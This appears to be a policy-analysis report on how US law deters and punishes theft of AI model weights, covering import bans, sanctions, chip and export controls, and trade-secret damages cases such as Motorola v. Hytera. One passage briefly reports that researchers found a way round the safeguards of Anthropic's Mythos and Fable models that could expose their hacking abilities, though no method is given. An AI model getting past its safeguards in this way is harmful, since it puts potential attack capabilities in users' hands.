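The owner of a trade secret can ask the US International Trade Commission to block imports of foreign goods made using the secret. Under Section 337, the owner must show that it had a secret, that the foreign company wrongly obtained and used it, and that the resulting imports injure an American industry or threaten to. An administrative judge hears the case, the commission makes the final decision, and the president has 60 days to overrule it. Customs officers then stop the goods at the border, so the order works even if the company has no American property. Most investigations take about 16 to 18 months, according to The National Law Review (2026).

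An import ban can apply even when the theft took place entirely abroad. Amsted, a Chicago company, had licensed a secret process for casting steel railway wheels to foundries in China. TianRui, a Chinese manufacturer, failed to get a licence and then hired nine employees from one of the foundries. A judge at the US International Trade Commission found that TianRui had misappropriated 128 trade secrets, and the commission banned imports of its wheels for ten years. TianRui argued that American law could not govern what had happened in China. In 2011 an appeals court rejected this argument by two votes to one, because the ban addressed the harm the imports did in the United States.

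TianRui could still make the wheels and sell them in other countries. The import ban protected Amsted's U.S. business but did not recover its secrets or take away the profits TianRui earned elsewhere.

Even a permanent import ban would have little effect on a thief that sells mainly in China. Sinovel, a Chinese maker of wind turbines, had agreed to buy more than $800 million of products and services from American Superconductor, which supplied the electronics and software that controlled the turbines. In 2011 Sinovel recruited an American Superconductor engineer in Austria, who copied the software's source code for Sinovel, and it no longer needed its supplier. American Superconductor lost more than $1 billion in market value and cut almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce.

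Investigators found American Superconductor's stolen code in turbines that Sinovel had sold in Massachusetts, which helped prosecutors bring a case in the United States. A jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018. The judge put American Superconductor's losses at more than $550 million but fined Sinovel only $1.5 million, and Sinovel agreed to a $57.5 million settlement with the company. The fine and settlement, which came seven years after the theft, totalled about 11 per cent of the loss. A US import ban on Sinovel's turbines would have cost it only a small part of its sales.

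### What an import ban would miss in a stolen model

A stolen model can reach American users over the internet without passing through a port, so an import ban may not stop it. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), the Federal Circuit considered digital designs for dental braces that a company in Pakistan had sent to Texas over the internet. It ruled that the US International Trade Commission's power covers only physical goods. Under that ruling, an American who uses a stolen model on a server in Shanghai is not importing anything the commission can exclude. The commission might be able to exclude a phone or robot that came with the model inside it.

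A company could also keep the stolen model for its own engineers, who might use it to write software or help train a new model. Customs officers would have nothing to inspect, and the owner might never find out. Or the company could publish the weights for free, which would hurt the original developer's sales but leave the United States no sales by the thief to block. Even where the commission has power, 16 to 18 months is a long time to wait for protection when newer models will soon replace the product.

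PAIPA sanctions would work better than import bans against an online service. If a company sells access to the model abroad, restrictions on bank transfers and foreign exchange could make it harder to collect payment, and a full asset freeze would stop American hosting companies from doing business with it. The sanctions would have much less effect on a company that earned its money in yuan and ran the model in its own data centres.

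### How much can chip restrictions do?

Any company that runs a stolen model needs chips, whether it sells access or keeps the model to itself. The Commerce Department has already used the Entity List to limit nearly 20 organisations' access to American cloud, AI and quantum computing technology, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce limits 19 Chinese, Taiwanese companies from buying U.S. tech*.

But running a single copy doesn't take many chips. A model with one trillion weights, taking up two terabytes, could fit in the memory of 15 Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each. Two standard eight-chip servers would be enough. Mint's *Who is behind China's $270 million AI server network*, drawing on a Reuters investigation, describes a financing deal in China that used 128 eight-chip servers as security, at up to $450,000 per server. At that price, two servers would cost $900,000. If all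 128 had as much memory as the servers in this example, they could run 64 copies.

Chip restrictions therefore can't keep a well-funded laboratory from using stolen weights internally, but they can limit how many customers it serves and how quickly it trains a successor. These limits seem to matter to Chinese companies, judging by their reported efforts to get round them. Asianet Newsable's *Alice Huang-Linked Firms Reportedly Used DeepSeek Funding Round* relays a report in The Information that DeepSeek raised about $15.8 billion between July and October 2026. According to unnamed sources, DeepSeek's representatives introduced investors to companies that could supply Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. If this is accurate, the restrictions are a burden on DeepSeek but leave it ways to get the chips.

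The government can also act against suppliers. On 24 November Commerce added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, to the Entity List. American authorities are investigating whether it helped Chinese customers obtain restricted Nvidia technology, and the company denies wrongdoing. Cutting off such a supplier makes stolen weights less valuable to the customers who depend on it, and officials can do this without knowing who stole them. But because the measure affects all those customers, it doesn't punish a thief more than a laboratory that trained its own model.

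### No laboratory listed for copying

As of early December 2026, the United States does not appear to have put any Chinese AI laboratory on the Entity List for copying an American model, though it has listed some for other reasons. TechRepublic's *China's AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms* reports that the Commerce Department listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence for developing large models and advanced chips to support China's military. The department had listed Zhipu, now called Z.AI, on similar grounds in January 2025. In June 2026 the government decided against listing DeepSeek, according to Awesome Capital's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a blog post that passes on a report from unnamed sources.

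The government did stop its own agencies from using DeepSeek. An order from the Department of Homeland Security requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. It took effect on 24 July 2026 but did not appear in the Federal Register until 20 October, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The defence and intelligence chiefs issued parallel orders without giving reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

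Homeland Security's stated reasons for ordering DeepSeek off government systems were about security and did not include the copying of American models. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) lists them: DeepSeek keeps data on servers in China, where the government has extensive access to private companies' systems; it collects users' personal information; staff might type sensitive material into its applications; and the models might contain malware or other weaknesses. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* mentions the distillation accusations only as background.

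The department acted under a 2018 law on supply-chain security that officials had barely used. A council of several agencies investigates a supplier and makes a recommendation. The supplier has 30 days to respond, and can appeal an order in federal court within 60 days of learning about it. The first order came only in September 2025, against the Swiss software company Acronis, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025).

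DeepSeek itself probably loses little from the federal order to remove its products. It gives its models away, and the Commerce Department and the Navy had already banned it from their devices. Private companies and individuals can still use it (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). Agencies can also ask for exceptions, for example when removing a product would interfere with essential work (ExecutiveGov, *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*, 2026).

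The order may affect American software companies more, because it also covers other suppliers' products that use DeepSeek's models. Many contractors must check their government work for such products and report any they find within three business days. A similar order could discourage American companies from building on a free model that officials believed contained stolen weights. But officials would have to show that the model posed a supply-chain risk, and the thief's customers in China and elsewhere could keep using it.

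### Companies with little left to lose

Operation Zero, for example, already had little to lose from sanctions. It worked from Russia and advertised the Russian government as a customer. According to the State Department, Zelenyuk had probably set up his company in the Emirates partly to avoid existing American sanctions on Russian bank accounts. New financial sanctions could close that route, but they could hardly convince him that buying the tools had left him worse off.

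The AI laboratory Z.AI had been on the Entity List for more than a year and a half when three US agencies accused it of taking part in distillation campaigns. If the accusation is true, the listing did not deter it. The Commerce Department had listed the company for its military links, so giving up distillation would not have removed the stated reason for the listing.

The threat of sanctions deters theft only insofar as stealing makes them more likely or more severe. Suppose sanctions would cost a laboratory $1 billion, and it thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of being sanctioned for military work even if it steals nothing. If stealing raises that chance to 60 per cent, the threat adds $200 million to the expected cost of the theft, rather than the $600 million it would add if the laboratory otherwise faced no risk of sanctions. The threat therefore becomes a weaker deterrent as Washington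 sanctions Chinese laboratories more readily for other reasons.

Still, further sanctions can hurt a company that is already on the Entity List. Z.AI sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026, a year after Commerce added it to the list. PAIPA sanctions could forbid Americans to buy significant amounts of its shares and restrict its dealings in dollars. They could also apply to its chief executive and directors personally. An executive with savings abroad or children at an American university may worry more about personal sanctions than about another restriction on the company.

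The government would also have to convince companies that it will treat them better if they stop stealing. That promise is hard to keep because removing a company from the Entity List requires a unanimous vote. PAIPA gives the president more freedom to waive sanctions, but a company may expect him to grant a waiver as a concession in trade talks, whether or not the company has stopped stealing.

Alibaba, another of the companies accused of distillation, has far more to lose than Operation Zero. Its shares trade in New York and it sells cloud services in many countries, so a credible threat of sanctions might well make it refuse stolen weights. But sanctions would also hurt American shareholders and probably provoke Beijing, so Alibaba has some reason to doubt that a president would impose them.

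## Does export-control law add a stronger criminal threat?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the Commerce Department its power over the Entity List, also makes it a crime to export a controlled item without a licence. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, longer than for either trade-secret theft or economic espionage. An engineer who takes model weights abroad risks that sentence only if the weights need an export licence at the time. Since January 2025 the US government has introduced and then withdrawn two licence requirements that could have applied.

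### What counts as an illegal export

*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office, outlines the export-control system. The president can restrict exports to protect national security and support foreign policy, and must do so mainly through the Commerce Department. The department keeps a list of controlled items, can require licences to export them, and investigates violations.

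Sending or taking an item out of the United States in any way is an export. A drive in a suitcase counts, and so does a file sent to a server in another country. Releasing controlled technology or source code inside the United States to a foreign national who is not a permanent resident is a deemed export. Moving a controlled item from one foreign country to another is a re-export and may need its own licence.

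Prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted wilfully. Courts generally take this to mean that he knew his conduct was unlawful, even if he did not know which rule he was breaking. The Supreme Court read the word this way in *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun sales.

### Category 4E091

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule on advanced chips and AI models. It added model weights to the export control list for the first time, as category 4E091. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the category covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. A cluster of 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second,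 would need almost four months to do that many. Officials would refuse licence applications by default.

The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes a companion provision for weights that companies produced abroad with American technology, and guidance for American cloud companies that train a covered model for the US subsidiary of a foreign firm and then hand over the weights. The drafters evidently had lawful businesses in mind, but the licence requirement applied to the weights themselves, so a thief who took them abroad would also have broken it.

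Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. A year later GAO concluded that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not formally rescinded it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) then advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, partly because the Act has a five-year limitation period.

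Commerce rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, in a new regulation that mainly restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the regulation removed category 4E091. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that it also removed the provision on weights produced abroad.

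### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, while category 4E091 was still in the regulations, Commerce ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Another American company had told officials that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards, which could give users access to the models' full hacking abilities. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports that Commerce's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models.

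Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June, Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 and exempted foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Commerce withdrew the remaining requirements, including those for deemed exports, on 30 June.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers that Commerce claimed. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets officials tell a particular company, by private letter, that it needs a licence because its exports might reach foreign military intelligence. Commerce had often used such letters to stop companies selling chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations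 Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called it unprecedented for such a letter to cover every foreigner in the world.

The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised companies that letting foreigners use software in the cloud was not an export if the foreigners did not receive the technology or source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. The Remote Access Security Act would settle whether the government has that power, but it had not become law as of November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

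That dispute has little bearing on theft, since a person who copies weights gets the file itself. A bigger problem for prosecutors would have been that Commerce addressed the order to Anthropic. An engineer who stole Fable's weights that June could have argued that only the company had to get a licence.

The table shows how often the rules have changed.

| Period | Licence requirement for frontier weights |
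|---|---|
| Before 13 January 2025 | No category for weights |
| 13 January to 14 May 2025 | 4E091 in effect, but companies did not yet have to comply |
| 15 May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | 4E091 in effect on paper, with a policy of not enforcing it |
| 12 to 30 June 2026 | Also a directive to Anthropic on its Mythos and Fable models |
| Since 19 November 2026 | No category for weights |

### What covers weights now

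As of early December 2026, no category on the control list names model weights, but a few general restrictions may still apply. The Entity List usually requires a licence for exports to listed parties of anything that falls under the Commerce Department's export rules, including items that no category names. Commerce also restricts exports to military intelligence services in China, Russia and some other countries. Unpublished weights probably fall under the rules as either software or technology, but no court appears to have decided the question.

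An engineer who delivered stolen weights to Z.AI, which is on the Entity List, might therefore commit an export offence today. He probably would not commit one by taking the same file to a Chinese laboratory that is not on the list, provided he had no dealings with military intelligence.

### An engineer with a drive

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco copies his employer's closed weights to a drive, flies to Shanghai and gives them to an AI company in return for a job. Prosecutors could consider three charges.

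| What prosecutors must prove | Trade-secret theft, 18 USC 1832 | Economic espionage, 18 USC 1831 | Export offence, 50 USC 4819 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the weights | They were a trade secret connected with a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | They were a trade secret | They needed a licence for that destination or recipient |
| About the act | He knowingly took or copied them without permission | The same | He took or sent them abroad without a licence |
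| About the benefit | He intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically | He intended or knew that a foreign government, an entity it controls or its agent would benefit | Nothing |
| About the owner | He intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner | Nothing | Nothing |
| About the law | Nothing | Nothing | He knew that what he was doing was unlawful |
| Maximum prison term | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |

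The theft charge fits these facts well. Economic espionage is much harder to prove, because the engineer may not know or care about any link between his new employer and the Chinese government. The espionage counts against Linwei Ding failed for lack of proof on this point.

In an export case, prosecutors would not have to prove that the developer had taken reasonable measures to protect the weights, so the developer would not have to defend its security in court. Prosecutors would not have to prove an economic motive either, which could matter if an engineer gave the weights to a foreign university because he thought powerful models should be shared. The charge could also apply where there was no theft, such as if the developer's chief executive sent the weights abroad with the company's consent.

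But the case depends on the date of the flight. If the engineer left in December 2026, and his new employer was not on the Entity List, the export charge would probably fail because he would not have needed a licence. If he left in December 2025 with a model above the training threshold, category 4E091 was legally in effect. Its later removal would not necessarily prevent his prosecution. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court allowed a prosecution for breaking a wartime price rule that the government had since withdrawn.

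The defendant's lawyers could make a better argument from the government's announcement in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and meant to rescind it. They could say he did not believe he needed a licence. Prosecutors could reply that he was stealing and knew that was illegal. A court might still want proof that he knew it was unlawful to take the file out of the country, and not just that he knew the file was not his.

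If Commerce brought back a control on weights, developers could make it easier to prove that an engineer knew the export was illegal. They could label the files as export-controlled and have every engineer with access sign a statement that taking them abroad without a licence is a crime. Engineers would also learn the penalty from the statement.

### A sentence that does not depend on loss

An export charge could add more to the actual sentence than one would expect from its 20-year maximum. Unlike the sentencing guideline for trade-secret theft, the one for export offences does not depend on the owner's financial loss. Under the rules in force when Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding, the offence level started at 26 if the defendant evaded national-security controls and at 14 otherwise. Before other adjustments, the range for a first offender is 63 to 78 months at level 26 and 15 to 21 months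 at level 14.

In the earlier illustration, an insider in the United States had a 25.2 per cent chance of conviction. If he were charged only with theft and the court found no loss, the guideline range would be zero to six months, so his expected prison term would be at most a month and a half. An export-control conviction at level 26 would raise it to about 18 months. Judges can depart from the guidelines, and it is uncertain whether a court would treat a control on weights as a national-security control. Even so, a working export control might lengthen insiders' sentences more than raising the maximum for trade-secret theft would.

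The export offence would also allow a longer sentence when an engineer copied a single file and faced only one count of theft, which carries at most ten years. A judge who thought that too short could order part of the export sentence to run after the theft sentence.

### How prosecutors enforce export controls

A case from March 2026 suggests whom such a law would reach. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), three men conspired to send American-assembled servers containing restricted AI chips to buyers in China. The FBI said the scheme involved billions of dollars' worth of servers. Agents arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, an American, and Ting-Wei Sun, a citizen of Taiwan, on the day prosecutors unsealed the charges. Ruei-Tsang Chang, also from Taiwan, was a fugitive. The announcement names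 none of the Chinese buyers as defendants.

Prosecutors say the men falsified documents, routed servers through other countries and set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors. They would have needed these tricks because servers are large and expensive, their sale and transport leave invoices and shipping records, and officials can count them in a warehouse.

Someone smuggling weights needs to hide only a drive, or nothing if he sends the file over the internet. Customs officers are unlikely to notice either, so investigators would depend on the developer's logs, as they do for trade-secret theft. Export law would therefore increase the penalty but do little to increase the chance of detection. It might help if a developer noticed the copying while an engineer was on his way to the airport with the weights. Agents could then arrest him for attempting an illegal export, although they could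 already arrest him for the theft.

### The thieves it would miss

An export charge would not make an intelligence officer or hacker in Beijing any easier to arrest. But export-control law could apply to foreign companies that took no part in the theft, because Commerce's rules also forbid people to buy, use or pass on an item they know was exported illegally. If weights were export-controlled, a foreign laboratory could break this rule by knowingly running smuggled ones. The United States would still have to find out what the laboratory was running, and then arrest its staff or collect a fine.

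Almost all the added deterrence would therefore affect insiders and helpers who live in the United States or travel to countries that would extradite them. These people already face the greatest threat from existing law, though the sentences are often short.

### Costs for lawful users

The June directive mostly harmed lawful users. Woodward and Rogoyski write in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to the models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They argue that dependent countries should now negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a fallback. If foreign customers follow that advice, American developers will lose business over a security measure unrelated to theft.

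The order also left companies unsure whether to check the nationality of everyone who uses an AI model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to consider doing so. A permanent rule on deemed exports would be even harder on developers, because so many leading AI researchers come from China. A developer might need a licence before a Chinese engineer could open the weights he had helped to train. Some supporters of stronger security would welcome fewer people having access, but this rule would restrict access by nationality, regardless of how trustworthy people were.

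Commerce could avoid most of these drawbacks with a narrower rule that controlled only the transfer of weights files out of the country. Customers abroad could then still use the models over the internet. Commerce could also exempt developers' foreign employees in the United States, as it did for Anthropic's on 26 June. An exempt employee who carried the file abroad would still be exporting it. Mayer Brown suggests Commerce could use a holding category on the control list to publish the technical thresholds that concern it. Engineers could then find out whether the weights they worked on needed a licence, which they could not do from a private letter to their employer.

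Even a narrow rule would affect honest developers. A company that runs its model in data centres in Europe or Asia has to put a copy of the weights there, and would need a licence or an exemption for each country. A control could also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should protect free speech. That question matters more to developers who want to publish their own weights than to an engineer who steals someone else's, so Commerce could probably defend the rule more easily if it covered only weights that their owners keep secret.

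## How much would a court award, and could it be collected?

A developer can sue a thief without waiting for a prosecutor, and it only has to show that its account is more likely true than not. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) lets a federal court base damages on what the owner lost or what the thief gained. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can raise the award to as much as three times that amount. For a frontier model the total could exceed $1 billion, but a large award deters only a thief who expects to pay it.

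### How courts calculate damages

| Measure | What the court counts | Difficulty with stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | Profits the owner would have made without the theft | The owner must show which sales it lost |
| Thief's profits | What the thief earned from the secret | A laboratory that sells access at a loss has none |
| Avoided costs | What the thief would have spent to get the same result honestly | Courts disagree about when to allow it |
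| Reasonable royalty | What a licence would have cost | Developers rarely license closed weights, so there are few prices to compare |
| Exemplary damages | Up to twice the other damages | The owner may be unable to collect them |

The thief's profits and avoided costs are both forms of unjust enrichment. An owner can claim them as well as its own loss, provided it does not count the same money twice. A royalty replaces the other forms of compensation. A court can add exemplary damages of up to twice the compensation, so an owner can receive at most three times its compensation, plus its lawyers' fees.

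The owner's lost profits may be small, because a customer who pays for a stolen model might otherwise have bought a different company's model or used a free one. If the thief has made a profit, the owner can prove it as in copyright cases, where the owner shows the revenue and the defendant has to prove what the court should deduct, according to Faegre Drinker's *Trade Secret Remedies After Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corp. Ltd* (2024). But a laboratory might use stolen weights for years without earning anything from them directly, for example by having the model write software for its own staff.

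Avoided costs would therefore often be a developer's largest claim.

### Syntel, PPG and the costs a thief avoids

TriZetto, which makes software for health insurers, gave a subcontractor, Syntel, access to its trade secrets. After the two companies fell out, Syntel used the secrets to upgrade the software for one large insurer and made a profit of $823,899. TriZetto's expert estimated that the company had lost $8.5 million in profits. The jury instead awarded almost $285 million for the development costs that Syntel had avoided, about 346 times Syntel's profit.

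In *Syntel Sterling Best Shores Mauritius, Ltd. v. The TriZetto Group* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit threw out that award of avoided development costs. It reasoned that TriZetto still had its secrets, that the software had become more valuable since Syntel misused them, and that an injunction had stopped Syntel from using them again. Making Syntel pay the development costs as well would therefore punish it rather than compensate TriZetto. TriZetto had also told the trial court that claiming both lost profits and avoided costs would be double counting, and the appeals court did not award it the $8.5 million in lost profits instead.

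The judges accepted that awarding avoided costs could be fair in other cases, such as when a thief uses the secret to develop a competing product, when a thief destroys the secret's value, or when a court cannot stop the thief from profiting further.

A year earlier, in *PPG Industries Inc v. Jiangsu Tie Mao Glass Co Ltd* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit had upheld an award of avoided costs to an owner that could show no loss. PPG, an American manufacturer, had developed a new plastic for aircraft windows. A former employee gave the details to Jiangsu Tie Mao, a Chinese competitor, in return for a job and a signing bonus. Tie Mao removed PPG's name from the drawings and asked PPG's subcontractor to make the same moulds. The subcontractor told PPG, which told the FBI.

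There was no evidence that Tie Mao had sold any products made with the plastic, but the judges agreed that it had gained by skipping the research. They upheld damages of $8.8 million, which the trial court had tripled to $26.4 million. This case also had an injunction, but the judges thought it covered future use and the damages covered past use.

PPG won under Pennsylvania law, which is worded similarly to the DTSA. Tie Mao ignored the lawsuit for well over a year, so the court took PPG's account of the theft as true. The New York judges in Syntel's case declined to follow that ruling. They also disagreed with a Chicago ruling that had upheld $140 million for the head start an Indian company gained from a rival's secrets.

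Neither ruling binds the federal courts in California, where several frontier developers are based. In a 2003 case that the PPG judges cited, the appeals court for California upheld a $9 million award for three years of avoided development costs, at $3 million a year. The case predates the DTSA, but it suggests that a developer in California might be able to claim avoided costs.

A laboratory that sells access to a stolen model, or publishes the weights, would probably owe avoided costs under either approach. The disagreement matters more when the developer discovers the theft early. Suppose a rival has loaded the weights and run some tests by the time a court orders it to stop. The developer may get very little if the judge follows the Syntel decision, because it has kept its customers and its secret, but under the PPG decision the developer could claim the cost of developing the model.

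The Syntel approach therefore weakens deterrence, because a thief can expect to owe large damages only if the theft succeeds. Similarly, a court in a criminal case may find little loss when the owner catches the thief quickly.

An engineer who copies the weights but never uses them might not owe avoided costs even under the PPG approach, because the judges relied on evidence that Tie Mao had used the secrets. But they read "use" broadly, citing an earlier decision that relying on a secret to speed up research counts as use. That would cover a laboratory that studied a stolen model to train its own.

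### What Motorola won from Hytera

Motorola Solutions, an American company, and Hytera, a Chinese one, are the main competitors in two-way radios. After failing to match Motorola's digital radios, Hytera hired three Motorola engineers in Malaysia, offering one of them shares that were later worth about $2.5 million. Two of the engineers downloaded more than 10,000 technical documents. Hytera's radios came to contain Motorola's source code, including small coding errors in the same places, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's decision in *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2024).

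Motorola sued in March 2017 and won in 2020. The table shows what has happened to the money since then. The payment figures come from Wolf (2026), *Motorola Solutions Recovers $232 Million From Hytera as Landmark Trade Secret Case*.

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jury's award | $764.6 million |
| After the trial judge's reductions | $543.7 million |
| With interest, costs and lawyers' fees | $631.6 million |
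| DTSA damages upheld on appeal in 2024 | $407.4 million |
| Paid against the judgment by 4 July 2026 | $232 million |
| Royalties paid separately on later sales | $61 million |

The trial judge removed $73.6 million in avoided research costs because Motorola was already receiving Hytera's profits, and awarding both would have compensated it twice. He then cut the exemplary damages to keep them at twice the compensation. The rest of the $543.7 million was for copyright infringement, and the appeals court told the trial court to recalculate that part.

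Most of the dispute was about sales outside the United States. Faegre Drinker's *Seventh Circuit Confirms Extraterritorial Reach of the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2024) reports that the appeal judges allowed Motorola to recover Hytera's profits on these sales under the DTSA, the first time a federal appeals court had applied the Act to conduct abroad. The owner has to show that someone committed "an act in furtherance" of the misappropriation in the United States. Mintz's *Trade Secret Thieves Beware* (2024) explains that Hytera met this condition by displaying its radios at an American trade show, even though its recruits took the secrets in Malaysia.

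Motorola could not recover profits on foreign sales under copyright law because it had not proved that the engineers copied the code from its server in Illinois rather than from a duplicate overseas. A developer that keeps copies of its weights in several countries should therefore make sure its logs record which copy a thief took. Proof that the thief copied from an American server would make a DTSA claim over foreign sales much easier. Without it, the developer would need another link to the United States, such as the thief promoting the model to American customers.

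### How much Hytera has paid

By July 2026 Hytera had paid about 37 per cent of the original judgment. Motorola's accounts suggest that Hytera paid almost all of this in 2025 and 2026, eight or nine years after Motorola sued. Hytera's two American subsidiaries had gone into bankruptcy in 2020. The appeal judges said that Hytera had deleted stolen documents, presented fabricated evidence and obstructed Motorola's efforts to find out how much Hytera could pay.

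The trial court at first refused to ban Hytera's radios and ordered a royalty of 100 per cent of its profits on them instead. Hytera was also slow to pay that. Motorola Solutions (2025) announced that a judge had held Hytera in contempt for a third time and ordered it to pay over $70 million more on a series of redesigned radios. Hytera has since put the royalties on that series at about $116 million. It has appealed, and Wood (2026) reports in *7th Circ. Questions Contempt On Hytera Radio Redesign* that the appeal judges seemed unsure in July 2026 that it owed those royalties.

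Criminal charges may have encouraged Hytera to pay the civil judgment, since it paid much of what it owed between agreeing to plead guilty in January 2025 and being sentenced in March 2026. The judge found that Hytera had cost Motorola $214 million in profits, but its civil payments cancelled out the restitution it would otherwise have owed. Bott (2026), in *Hytera Fined $50M For Stealing Motorola Trade Secrets*, reports that prosecutors had asked for more than $290 million on top of the civil case, but the fine was $50 million.

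The civil courts also achieved more than the police did. *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million for Conspiring To Steal Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, 2026) reports that prosecutors had charged seven Hytera employees. One pleaded guilty, and there are arrest warrants for the other six.

Whether the theft has been profitable so far is a close question. The trial judge counted $272 million in profits from the stolen technology between 2010 and June 2019, and the $61 million in royalties is roughly what Hytera earned on one later series, for a total of about $333 million. Hytera has paid $293 million, and the fine brings its bill to $343 million. So almost two decades after it began recruiting Motorola's engineers, Hytera is giving back roughly what it gained, leaving aside its legal costs and the benefit of having the money in the meantime.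 If Motorola collects the rest, Hytera will have lost money on the theft.

### What are stolen weights worth?

PPG had to present its development costs twice because the trial judge found some items in its first calculation too vague. The judge accepted about 89 per cent of the second. A frontier developer's accounts would be harder to check. Its final training run has a fairly clear price, but by then the developer has also paid for failed runs, small experiments, data and years of salaries, and much of that spending also helped it build other models. TriZetto had spent over $500 million developing its software, but its expert claimed $285 million, counting only costs from 2004 to 2014 and leaving out research that clients had funded.

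A court should consider what the thief would have spent to develop the model, using the owner's costs only as a guide. If the final training run cost $100 million and the research behind it $400 million, an inexperienced start-up might have needed $500 million to produce the same model. An established laboratory could argue that it already knew the methods and had saved only the $100 million. With maximum exemplary damages, the award would be $1.5 billion against the start-up and $300 million against the laboratory.

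The thief could also argue that the model had become cheaper to produce by the time he used it, because chips and training methods keep improving. If a free model was almost as good, he might say he had saved only the cost of closing the gap between the two. Moonshot's alleged imitation of Anthropic's Fable model within weeks of its release suggests that such a gap can close quickly. A court might then have to decide how much of the stolen model's value came from being a few months ahead.

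Developers now replace their leading models within months. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's profit halves every six months. It will have earned 75 per cent of its lifetime profit after a year, and 89 per cent after 19 months, which is how long Google took to question Linwei Ding. A court order that arrived after two years would protect only the last 6 per cent or so.

This helps a developer answer the reasoning in Syntel's case, where the injunction came while TriZetto's software was still gaining value. If an injunction comes too late to protect a model, the developer can argue that only money will compensate it. The thief would reply that the old model lost its value because the developer released a better one.

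Damages would be especially hard to calculate for a model the developer had not released. If a company keeps a model off the market because it could help people carry out cyberattacks, it has no sales to lose. Theft of such a model may have the worst consequences, but the court would have to base damages on the development costs the thief avoided or guess at a royalty.

Those consequences would mostly fall on other people. If criminals used a stolen model to shut down a hospital, the hospital could not recover its losses under the DTSA, because only the owner of the secret can sue. The developer could not claim those losses for the hospital either. Exemplary damages would not make up the difference, because they are capped at twice the developer's own compensation. If a theft cost the developer $50 million and the public $5 billion, and the court based compensation only on the developer's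 loss, the award could be at most $150 million.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A foreign laboratory steals weights that would have cost it $500 million to develop. If the court accepted that figure and added the maximum exemplary damages, the award would be $1.5 billion. The developer has a 20 per cent chance of winning a judgment, allowing for the possibility that it never discovers the theft. The laboratory has $20 million in assets that the developer could collect.

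The payment it should expect is

*E* = *p* × min(*A*, *R*)

Here *p* is the chance of a judgment, *A* is the award, *R* is the value of the assets the developer can reach, and "min" means the smaller of *A* and *R*. The result is 20 per cent of $20 million, or $4 million, which is less than 1 per cent of what the laboratory saved.

The table changes one or more of these figures at a time.

| Case | Award | Reachable assets | Chance of judgment | Expected payment |
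|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign laboratory | $1.5 billion | $20 million | 20% | $4 million |
| The same, with exemplary damages of up to five times compensation | $3 billion | $20 million | 20% | $4 million |
| The same, with no exemplary damages | $500 million | $20 million | 20% | $4 million |
| The same, with a likelier judgment | $1.5 billion | $20 million | 40% | $8 million |
| The same, with more reachable assets | $1.5 billion | $200 million | 20% | $40 million |
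| Domestic rival | $1.5 billion | $5 billion | 20% | $300 million |
| Domestic rival, with exemplary damages of up to five times compensation | $3 billion | $5 billion | 20% | $600 million |

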